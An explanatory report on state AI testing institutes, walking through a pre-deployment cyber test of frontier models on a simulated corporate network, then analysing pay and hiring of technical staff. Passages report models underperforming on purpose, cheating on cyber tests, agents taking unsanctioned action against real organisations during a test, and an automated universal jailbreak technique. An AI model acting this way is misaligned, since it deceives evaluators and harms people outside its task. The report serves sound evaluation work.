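# Building government technical capacity to evaluate frontier AI systems

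## What is a state AI testing institute, and what must its staff be able to do?

A state AI testing institute is a government body whose technical staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain opened the first one and the United States announced its own in the same week of November 2023, when Bletchley Park hosted an international AI safety summit. The European Commission followed in 2024 with the European AI Office. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI, or the UK institute), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one (the US centre) began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since autumn 2026.

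*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the UK government's case for a state testing body. Most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon can require classified knowledge, and ministers argued that only governments could run tests of that kind. They also doubted that the state could write good rules for a technology it did not understand. The new body's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

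Testing, setting standards and regulating are different jobs, though people often confuse them. A tester finds out what a model can do. A standards body writes down agreed methods and thresholds so that different testers can compare their results on the same model. A regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose fines. The UK institute is a tester. Its founders ruled out regulating, certifying any system as safe, or taking responsibility for release decisions, and its tests don't give a pass or fail. The US centre began inside the federal standards agency and combines testing with work on voluntary standards. The European AI Office is a regulator because it enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A body with no legal powers relies mostly on its credibility, so the UK institute needs staff whose findings a developer's own engineers will take seriously.

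### A pre-deployment test from start to finish

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model before its developer releases it. AISI had begun doing this by February 2024. The work has roughly seven steps, and a recent case illustrates most of them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes what happened when the institute had three OpenAI models attack the hardest simulated company network it had built.

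A test starts with a negotiation over access. The UK institute has relied from the beginning on pledges from companies, and the terms are usually set out in a voluntary document called an access agreement. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, for the technology site The Next Web, that the institute had a pre-release version of the model for four days, from 10 to 13 November. This was in the week before launch, and OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November. The testers had the model with its cyber safeguards off, meaning without the training and filters that normally make it refuse to help with hacking. With safeguards on, it is hard to tell whether a model is unable to attack a network or is only refusing to. This step needs people who can negotiate with a company's lawyers, and at least one technical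 person in the negotiations who knows which version of the model to ask for.

Next the institute chooses which risks to examine. The UK government named four areas at the outset: abilities that help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society such as manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, where a model deceives its operators or copies itself to other machines. No institute can test everything in a few days, so it needs specialists who can describe how a real attack would unfold and where a model's help would make a difference. These include biologists for biological risks and, for hacking, people who have broken into networks professionally, preferably some with security clearance who know what hostile states are doing.

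Building the tasks takes longest. The simplest kind is a set of questions with a marking scheme, which is quick to run but is a poor test of whether a model can complete a long job. For hacking, the traditional exercise is "capture the flag", a self-contained puzzle in which the solver exploits a flaw to find a hidden string of text. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described the institute's move away from public puzzles like these because they were too simple, too unrealistic and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders. The institute now builds cyber ranges, whole simulated networks with several operating systems and working defences.

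Zero Energy, one of these ranges, simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a report for the security news site Help Net Security, describes its layout. The network has separate zones for corporate work, management and research, each run on Active Directory, the Microsoft software that large organisations use to control who can log in to what. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run automated protection. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path that the builders had left for models to find. A model started on one machine with standard hacking tools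 and a connection to the network, but no login. Its goal was to obtain the scrambled password of the research zone's chief administrator, which would give it control of every Windows system in that zone.

Very few people can build something like this. It takes Windows network engineers, professional attackers to judge whether the defences are realistic, software engineers who can reset it between runs, and people who can keep the model contained. In a routine cyber test at the UK's AISI in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute had to notify the software platform GitHub and clean up what they had done. Internet access was off throughout the Zero Energy runs.

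The fourth step, elicitation, is getting the model to perform at its best. A model's score depends heavily on its instructions, the software that lets it use tools, and how long it is allowed to run. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing per attempt changes the measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A tester who stops too early can therefore report a dangerous model as harmless. Models may also underperform on purpose, and AISI has tested ten methods for detecting this. Elicitation requires machine-learning engineers with extensive practice running AI agents, and AI developers want to hire the same people.

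Testing the safeguards is a separate exercise from Zero Energy, which examined what the models can do with their safeguards removed. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, tries to talk or trick the protected version into helping. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's refusals across many requests, and it worked against the best-defended systems. Testers need both exercises to judge the risk, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous to the public than a moderately capable one with none.

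### Reading the result

Interpretation comes sixth, and here the December test is most instructive. Zorz and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site's explainer, between them give these figures:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
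| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months of construction, but Thesis9 pointed out that this compares passing a test with building one. No human team has a published time on this network for comparison.

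Nearly all the expense of a test like this is the specialists' time. Model usage cost only about $2,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $4,700 for GPT-6 Astra, a rough estimate made by multiplying the median cost per run by the number of runs.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network, but weaker evidence that it always does. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still succeed in twelve independent runs in a row about one time in twenty. A statistician can work that out easily, but checking that the successes were honest is harder. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so somebody has to go through the record of what the model did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Nobody can go through that by hand, so the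 institute's engineers have written their own software to find the passages worth a person's attention.

The institute drew what may be its most important finding from those records. Given only the objective, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of the operating system. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Staff can recognise original security research in a transcript only if they know the field well enough to tell a new technique from a textbook one.

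The stated limits are long. Zorz lists most of them, and they matter to different degrees:

- Nobody was defending the network. It had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- A misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in through the outer machines.
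- The builders had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that shields stored login secrets, because it ran badly on the simulation's hardware setup. Attackers commonly move through Windows networks by stealing such secrets.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment, and its software updates dated from before September 2026.

The router error weakens the result the most. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team says it aimed to find out whether models can discover and exploit a path through a network with no planted way in. The models did find such a path, but they started from a position close to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence about moving through a defended network, much weaker evidence about breaking in from outside, and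 no evidence about avoiding detection by a security team. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version. The team made the router error even with support from a specialist contractor and the national cyber agency, and an institute with less expertise might never have discovered it.

Other limits could instead make the results understate what the models can do. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A small network without cloud services is easier to navigate, but it also gives an attacker fewer openings. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting, and the Astra models might have finished faster.

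Whether these results are alarming depends partly on what "hardened" means. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical", its top tier, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish "against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal. The UK institute judged that its results support that rating for both Astra models, mainly on the second criterion. Irregular, a private testing company, seems to have reached a contrary view of the older model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular also scored it at only 52 per cent on evading detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The likeliest explanation is that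 the two testers define "hardened" differently, and that Irregular would not count an unmonitored network as fully hardened. A minister comparing the two reports needs an adviser who can recognise this.

The last step is reporting. The developer needs enough technical detail to reproduce and fix a problem. Ministers need about a page on what has changed and what they could do about it. The public version must leave out details that would help someone carry out an attack. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. The launch came a few days after the institute's test, but that timing does not establish that the test led to these measures. The public account came two weeks after the launch, alongside NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*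 (2026), which warned that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Officials who understand both the laboratory finding and the work of a hospital or bank are also scarce, and they are needed to turn the finding into advice that such organisations can use.

### Technical capacity

Technical capacity lets a government reach its own findings about a model instead of accepting the developer's. It consists of staff, computing power, model access, test materials and secure facilities. AISI, which had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, now says on its website that it has over 100, along with substantial computing resources and priority access to top models. The test materials are the question sets, practice networks and software that the staff have built. Secure facilities prevent leaks of unreleased models and of what they do in tests.

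Money alone can buy computing power and secure rooms, but staff and access to models are scarcer. Access depends on the companies, and staff must keep writing new tests because old ones go stale fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small and weakly defended network. The institute built harder simulations in response. It expected one of them, Zero Energy, to last a good while, but a model completed it the first time it was used. An institute that stopped hiring would soon have nothing useful to test with.

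### Getting people, keeping independence, and lasting

Governments are badly set up to hire these people. Most civil service posts have a pay grade that sets the salary range. Grades depend on rank and responsibility, often measured by how many people someone manages, and take little account of what the person could earn elsewhere. A brilliant 28-year-old who manages nobody ends up in a middle grade. Most posts are also filled through open competition, in which the department advertises, anyone may apply, and a panel picks the best candidate against published criteria. The procedure exists to stop ministers from giving jobs to friends, and it works, but it takes weeks or months, during which a good engineer may accept another offer. Many governments have hiring exceptions, which let them legally appoint someone without the usual competition.

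The people who know most about frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that build them, and many who join a state institute will later go back. This movement between a public body and the industry it oversees is called the revolving door. The UK institute encourages it deliberately. Its founding document includes thanks to companies for offering secondments, which are temporary loans of staff, and it uses its website to attract recruits by highlighting senior staff who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The revolving door gives the state knowledge it could hardly get any other way, but it also creates a risk of capture, in which a public body drifts towards serving the industry instead of the public. Even without bribes, officials who share friends, assumptions and career hopes with the people they examine may come to find the company's view reasonable. Testers who need the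 company's goodwill to see its next model also have a reason to soften their report on the current one.

An institute also has to last, and three years is too short a record to show whether it will. In 2023 the UK government promised to maintain its institute's annual funding for the rest of the decade, but only if the institute could show that it still needed the money. Ministers change, and the US centre's three names suggest how quickly a government's idea of such a body can shift. Much of the evidence on what lasts has to come from older mission agencies, which are public bodies built around one technical task, such as certifying aircraft or reviewing drugs. Some of these agencies have kept their skills for decades, while others have lost them.

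## Does higher pay bring better technical staff into government?

Governments can't match what AI companies pay, and the British and American testing institutes pay far less. Governments can still choose to pay more than their usual rates, and the question is how much better their recruits would be if they did. Economists have run good experiments on this, but with community workers and village health workers, whose other job offers are very different from an AI researcher's.

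### How far apart the salaries are

Anthropic's staff cost the company an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, an account of its updated prospectus. IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the same filing, puts share awards at $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion that Anthropic spent on its 5,300 employees that quarter. The rest, which covers salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to roughly $450,000 a year per employee. These averages cover the whole workforce, so researchers and engineers probably cost more. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was offering base salaries of over $400,000.

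OpenAI's London subsidiary is the closest comparison for the UK institute. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported from the subsidiary's accounts that it employed an average of 110 people that year on an average salary of about £794,000. Share awards and other benefits brought the cost to about £2.3 million each. A few very senior people can raise the average in a small office, so a typical engineer there may earn a good deal less. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* uses US visa filings to list base salaries for particular jobs, which reach $685,000 before shares and bonuses. The "Intelligence & Investigations" staff, who look for misuse of OpenAI's products, earn $320,000 to $382,500 for work fairly close to a testing institute's.

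American federal pay stops at about $250,000. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lists the top rate of the Executive Schedule, the scale for cabinet members and other senior appointees, as $253,100 in its *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Very few technical employees could earn a salary that high. Most white-collar federal staff are on the General Schedule, which is capped at the fourth level of the Executive Schedule, now $197,200. A separate scale for senior specialists and scientists runs from $151,661 to $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026).

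Bonuses help a little. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from an advocacy group that supports the Trump administration, explains that agencies can pay bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with OPM's approval. But total pay for the year can't exceed the top Executive Schedule rate, so someone already at the General Schedule ceiling can receive at most $55,900 more. The brief urges OPM to extend "critical position pay", which can exceed that limit, to some AI jobs.

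### What a British recruit is paid

The UK's AI Security Institute gets round civil service pay grades by splitting salaries into base pay and a "technical talent allowance". In 2025, its *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* advertisement offered £65,000 to £75,000 at Level 3, the institute's lowest technical level. This consisted of £35,720 in base pay and an allowance of £29,280 to £39,280. The institute pays the allowance as part of the normal salary, and staff can spend it however they like, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

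The allowance doesn't count towards the pension, however. The employer contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary only, which came to about £10,350 at Level 3 in 2025. A contribution on the full £65,000 would have been about £18,800. The pension is still generous by private-sector standards, but a 28-year-old who expects to stay for two years may not value it much.

Base salaries have since gone up. The table compares the earlier salaries with those in the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed on 30 September 2026. The pension column applies the 28.97 per cent rate to the 2026 base salary.

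| Level | Total salary, 2025 and 2026 | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Employer pension, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

The institute cut the allowance by exactly as much as it raised the base salary, so a new Level 3 recruit gets the same total salary as a 2025 recruit, plus about £1,200 a year more in pension contributions. After a year of inflation, that is a small pay cut in real terms. AI companies were raising their pay over the same period.

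The UK institute pays well compared with other public-interest research employers in London. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised research associate posts in August at £45,505 to £51,465. The UK institute's lowest technical salary is £13,500 above the top of that range. Its highest technical salary, £145,000, is less than a fifth of the average salary at OpenAI's London office. The allowance lets the UK institute outbid universities and charities but barely narrows its pay gap with the companies.

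### Three experiments on pay and motivation

Opponents of higher public pay often worry that it attracts the wrong applicants. Someone who takes a modest salary to serve the public presumably cares about the work, and a large salary might bring in people who don't.

In 2011 the Mexican government needed 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, turned the recruitment drive into an experiment. The advertised wage was 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. All 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and attitudes to public service.

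The better-paid sites drew better applicants. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, reports that these applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test, or about three points on the usual scale, and had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs. Their public service motivation was also slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas critics of high pay would predict it to be lower.

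A gain of three IQ points would be hard to notice in an average recruit, but it matters more to an employer that hires only from the top of the pool. If scores follow a bell curve and their spread stays the same, a shift of that size raises the share of applicants more than two standard deviations above the old average from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent, giving a very selective employer about half as many again to choose from.

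Higher pay also made applicants more likely to accept a job. Dal Bó and colleagues randomised job offers among the eligible applicants, and 42.9 per cent accepted at the lower wage, compared with 58 per cent at the higher one. At the lower wage, every extra ten kilometres from home cut acceptance by 2.7 percentage points, while at the higher wage distance made almost no difference. They estimated a labour supply elasticity of about 2, meaning that raising pay by one per cent lets the government recruit about two per cent more people. They didn't follow the recruits into the job, so their study can't show whether the more able recruits did better work.

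A Zambian experiment followed recruits after they were hired. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) worked with the government as it recruited for a new community health post. The advertisement stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others, but the salary did not vary. There were 1,585 applicants in 48 districts, according to *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia*, a summary by IPA, which ran the fieldwork. After hiring, everyone got the same career prospects, as an earlier version of the paper explains (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2015, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*). Any later difference between the two groups must therefore come from who applied and got the job.

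Recruits who answered the career advertisements made 29 per cent more household visits. In their areas, more women gave birth in health facilities, more children had their vaccinations, and the share of underweight children fell by 25 per cent. These advertisements attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the difference appeared only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants cared as much about helping others as their counterparts did, and they got the jobs.

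Applicants' other options probably explain this, as the American Economic Association stresses in its summary of the research. A talented person can find a good career in many places, so one who applies for a rural health post most likely cares about the work as well as the career. Someone with few alternatives may apply for the career alone.

The evidence from Uganda is less encouraging. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied the recruitment of village health promoters by BRAC, a large development charity. Because the role was new and its earnings were uncertain, recruiters could quote different points in the range of likely earnings in different places. Quoting higher figures attracted more applicants and filled more vacancies, but also made people think the job did less good for the community and discouraged the applicants who cared most about helping others.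 This was a loss because the most public-spirited recruits stayed longer and performed better.

### Why the results differ

The findings from Zambia and Uganda are more alike than their headline results suggest. In both countries, the job that sounded more lucrative attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average. The Zambian government had enough candidates to choose the strongest, and among those the difference disappeared. The Ugandan posts were harder to fill, so recruiters could be less selective, and the people they hired were also less public-spirited on average.

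The effect of higher pay also depends on what applicants already know about the job. Most Mexicans have a fair idea of what a salaried government job is, so they learned little from a higher wage except that the job paid better. Ugandan villagers had never seen a health promoter, so they took the earnings figure as a clue to whether the role was closer to charity or to selling things.

The Mexican finding on motivation may also be a little too favorable. Applicants answered questions about compassion and civic duty in an exam for a job they wanted, and most people would try to sound public-spirited in that setting. Applicants at both wages had the same reason to exaggerate, which makes the comparison somewhat safer, but exaggeration can still hide a real difference between the groups. The Zambian evidence is more convincing because it includes what people did once they had the job.

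### Would AI researchers respond in the same way?

The Mexican figures don't apply to hiring frontier AI staff, because both wages offered in Mexico were close to what applicants could earn elsewhere. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, so the low offer was 12 per cent below that and the high one 17 per cent above. The high offer was a third more than the low one, and the same increase would take the UK institute's top salary to about £193,000, a quarter of the average at OpenAI's London office. A finance ministry would not approve a raise large enough to attract people who mainly want to be rich.

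Higher pay could still attract others. Some researchers would accept an 80 per cent pay cut in principle but can't afford one with children and a London mortgage. Academics and engineers at ordinary software companies earn much less than OpenAI's staff, so a government salary of £150,000 or £200,000 may be a raise for them. These groups are in roughly the same position as the Mexican applicants, and a few tens of thousands of pounds might well determine whether they take the job. But most of them will lack experience inside a frontier AI company.

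The Zambian reasoning fits better. Somebody who applies to a testing institute when they could earn several times as much at a company must want something other than the salary. That may be public service, early access to unreleased models, the freedom to publish, or experience that will be worth a lot in industry later. The UK institute's advertisements promote the first two. Its selection process includes a research interview, a technical assessment and a behavioural interview, which are probably better at finding out whether a person can do the work than why they want it. Low pay is a poor substitute for asking applicants about their motives, because it keeps out committed people who can't afford the job as well as greedy ones, and it doesn't deter ambitious people who plan to move to a better-paid job afterwards.

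The problem in Uganda seems unlikely to arise at current salaries. An offer of £145,000 is unlikely to make the UK institute look commercial when OpenAI pays its London staff five times as much. The worry applies more naturally to the AI companies. Anthropic presents itself as mission-driven, and Fortune reported that it was grappling with what might happen once its staff became extraordinarily wealthy.

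Government does not seem to be short of applicants. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that places cohorts of 1,000 technologists in agencies for a year or two, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. Expressing interest takes little effort, and it is unclear how many of them could test a frontier model. But the figure suggests that government is short of a particular kind of expert, and that raising pay across the board would be a wasteful way to find them. A targeted allowance like the British one makes more sense.

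No government has published an experiment on pay for AI specialists. The UK institute could still learn a fair amount by comparing how often candidates accept offers at the top and bottom of its pay ranges, which span £10,000 at each of Levels 3 to 6. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because stronger candidates presumably get the higher offers, but better than anyone has now.

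### What a better official is worth

Higher pay is worth its cost only if better staff do noticeably better work. Economists have measured this difference most precisely in procurement, where many officials buy the same thing and can be compared by the prices they pay.

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, examined 16 million purchases by public bodies in Russia. Some officials bought for more than one organisation, and some organisations used more than one official, so the researchers could separate each official's effect from the organisation's. Officials and organisations together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in prices paid for narrowly defined items. The quality of spending was also higher among buyers who paid less, so their lower prices did not simply reflect worse goods.

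Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, compared US federal offices that buy services and construction work, measuring competence largely from staff surveys. Because the best offices might also get the easiest contracts, the researchers looked at changes in competence caused by the deaths of certain employees, which were unrelated to the contracts. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. The researchers estimated that raising every office to NASA's standard would have saved $6.7 billion in overruns over the period studied. Cooperation among colleagues seemed to explain much of the effect.

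Neither study tests whether higher pay would have produced these better officials. Both suggest that the organisation matters a great deal, so an institute that hired a few outstanding people but gave them poor tools and no support might get little from them.

Skill probably matters even more in testing AI models than in buying, because a weak tester may miss a dangerous ability altogether, whereas a weak buyer overpays by some percentage. This is plausible but unmeasured, since test reports have no market price and two institutes rarely test the same model in the same way. Even so, higher pay would cost relatively little. Paying each of the UK institute's hundred or so technical staff an extra £50,000 a year would add about £5 million to its salary bill, roughly what OpenAI spends on two employees in London.

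### The financial regulators

The closest precedent is American financial regulation, where the government has tried to use pay to compete with a rich industry for professionals. In 1989, after hundreds of lenders had failed in the savings and loan crisis, Congress let the federal bank regulators set pay outside the General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale. It also told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's, which limited poaching between agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, stayed on the General Schedule and lost staff to Wall Street and to better-paid regulators. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, reported in 2001 that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000.

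In 2002, Congress allowed the SEC to raise its pay to match that of other federal financial regulators, though Wall Street still paid far more. Fewer staff left afterwards, but the technology crash had also made private jobs scarcer, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from pay. An AI testing institute loses people mainly to companies, so matching other agencies' pay would probably help it less than it helped the SEC.

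Higher pay did not make US financial regulators reliably competent. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about the fraudster Bernard Madoff since 1992 and had repeatedly failed to take basic steps to check his trading. Some of the botched examinations came after the SEC raised pay in 2002, and inexperienced staff contributed to the failures. The Office of Thrift Supervision had been exempt from the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, since its creation in 1989. It supervised Washington Mutual and IndyMac, two of the largest American lenders to fail in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish it in 2010.

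The SEC also struggled to fill posts even when it could offer better salaries. Accountants were in high demand after the Enron scandal, and the standard hiring procedure was too slow to recruit them. In 2003, a year after the pay reform, Congress had to pass a second law to let the agency hire accountants, economists and examiners without the usual competitive process.

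## How can a government hire AI specialists in weeks instead of months?

AI companies usually take about a week to get a recruit from application to first day at work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates hiring for Britain's civil service, explains there how it helped the UK institute compete. In the United States, the average federal hire took 101 days in the 2024 financial year, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

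Governments have tried to hire faster by making exceptions to hiring rules and, less often, by running the usual competitive hiring process better. Neither approach does much to shorten the weeks between accepting an offer and starting work, and security vetting can add months.

### Where the hundred days go

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the American procedure. The agency first needs a grade for the post and a job analysis, which lists the post's tasks and the skills they require. Managers can reuse an old analysis for a familiar job, but an agency hiring someone to jailbreak chatbots for the first time has to write a new one. The agency then advertises on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website. When applications close, human resources staff check who is eligible, decide who is qualified, and rank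 them, with priority for military veterans. The hiring manager starts interviews only after receiving the top-ranked group from human resources.

Screening is the weakest step in hiring for technical jobs. Human resources staff can rarely tell a good machine-learning engineer from a bad one, so for years they asked applicants to rate their own skills, often from one to five. About 90 per cent of openly advertised competitions relied only on those ratings and a human resources review of résumés, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024). Applicants who rated themselves as experts in everything did well, and managers often found nobody they wanted on the resulting list. Only half of the technical posts on USAJOBS led to a hire, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies find higher quality candidates under new Digital Service, OPM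 hiring pilot*. In May 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to stop ranking people by self-assessment and to include at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competition.

Of the 101 days, the Federation counts 55 between the request to hire and an accepted offer, and 46 between acceptance and the first day at work. A law that abolished competitive hiring would leave most of those 46 days in place, because recruits would still need background checks, passes and laptops, and many would have to work out their notice.

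The average federal hiring time rose by four days between 2021 and 2023, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. The government's 2025 hiring plan set a target of under 80 days, which could still mean more than eleven weeks, and required monthly progress reports, OPM announced. Other orders that year worked against faster hiring. A freeze stopped most civilian hiring from January until at least mid-October, and each agency now needs a committee to approve every vacancy it fills.

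### The British exception

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. A department needs the Commission's approval in advance to use an exemption at or above Pay Band 2, the grade of a director. The Commission applies this threshold by salary as well as grade, so it also covers well-paid engineers who manage nobody.

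The UK institute approached the Commission in 2024. The institute's parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly and that the rest of government didn't have the skills. The institute and the Commission then piloted "class approvals", which let a department make several exceptional appointments on fixed conditions, before it knows whom it will appoint and without asking about each person. A "bulk approval" does the same for a group whose names the department already knows.

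The conditions specified the type of role and the selection method, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission first allowed a small number of appointments. It checked that the institute met the conditions, required regular reports, and then raised the limit.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 33 people appointed this way in the half-year from April. Fifteen of them were appointed to the UK institute on 24-month terms, including its head of testing, its head of alignment and several software engineers. The institute probably made more appointments this way, because the list leaves out lower-paid recruits and anyone whose name is confidential.

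The Commission says it has since extended the approach to other organisations. The other people on its list are on secondment, mostly lawyers lent to the competition regulator and academics lent to the Foreign Office.

Exceptions are still a small part of British civil service recruitment. The Civil Service Commission considered 442 in the first eleven months of 2025, 176 of them at Pay Band 2 or above (Owen, 2025, *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*). Departments made 60,544 appointments in the 2024–25 financial year (Markson, 2025, *Civil service appointments down by 38%*). The 442 cases don't include every exception, since departments can approve many of the lower-paid ones themselves. The Commission's auditors check samples of exceptions alongside ordinary recruitment campaigns (Civil Service World, *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?*). The Commission reported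 that after one such audit, a department began to require evidence of urgency and senior approval for each exception.

Outsiders can't tell how much time class approvals save because the Commission gives no figure for how long the institute takes to hire. Both bodies also have an interest in calling the pilot a success.

### The American routes

American agencies can use more exceptions, but each has a limit that matters to a testing institute. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the legal think tank LawAI, covers the first four in the table.

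| Route | Who can come in | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule A: jobs for which OPM accepts that ordinary examining is impractical | Almost anyone, depending on the clause | 60 days a year for a "critical hiring need", 130 working days a year for academics, four years for fellowships |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) loans | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Closed to companies and independent researchers; two years, renewable once |
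| Expert and consultant appointments | Anyone with the expertise | Can't supervise staff or do the work of regular employees |
| Special government employee: a status given on top of another route | Part-time or short-term appointees | An expected 130 days or fewer in any 365 |
| Direct hire | Qualified applicants in shortage occupations | Ordinary pay and vetting still apply |
| Critical technical experts at NIST, the federal standards agency | Scientists, engineers and other professionals | 15 people; expires in August 2027 |

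An advantage of IPA loans is that the lender can keep paying some or all of the person's salary, and a philanthropic foundation can cover the cost. But the law bars for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations, from lending employees this way, which excludes most of the people who have worked on frontier models. The lender can also recall its employee at any time, and might well do so in an AI emergency.

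A government can hire a consultant straight from a company, but consultants are not allowed to do regular employees' work, which at a testing institute includes testing models. Agency lawyers could narrow the consultant's role until it was of little use, or refuse the appointment. Special government employees can keep their outside salaries and face somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules, but their 130-day limit leaves time for only a few tests, not for building and maintaining a new cyber range.

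For permanent jobs, direct hire is more useful. ExecutiveGov (2019) reported that NIST could use it to fill scientific and engineering posts in its upper pay bands without following the laws that give some candidates preference. NIST also has the most generous exception. Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets it appoint up to 15 critical technical experts regardless of the usual laws on appointment and pay, at salaries up to the vice president's. The US centre began inside NIST, but the cap of 15 covers the whole agency, which also works on subjects as varied as atomic clocks and building fires. The Energy Department can make up to 60 appointments under a similar provision. A Senate bill introduced in February 2026 would extend NIST's authority through 2035, but congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation, records no progress since the day it was introduced.

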